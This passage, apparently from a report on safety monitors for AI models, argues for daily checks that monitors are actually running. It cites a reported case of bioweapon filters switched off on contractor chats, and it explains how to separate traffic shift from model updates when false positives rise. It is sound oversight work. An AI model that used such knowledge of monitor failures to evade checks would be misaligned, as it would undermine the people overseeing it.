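The daily check guards against a simpler failure, in which the monitor does not run at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The classifiers may not have been activation probes, but any monitor could fail this way, and testing a saved probe offline would not reveal it.

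When traffic changes at the same time as the model, the developer should run old and recent prompts through both versions. If the false-positive rate is high only on recent prompts, and in both versions, the change in traffic is responsible. If it is high only in the new version, the update is responsible. To make this comparison, the developer must keep the previous weights at least until the next release.
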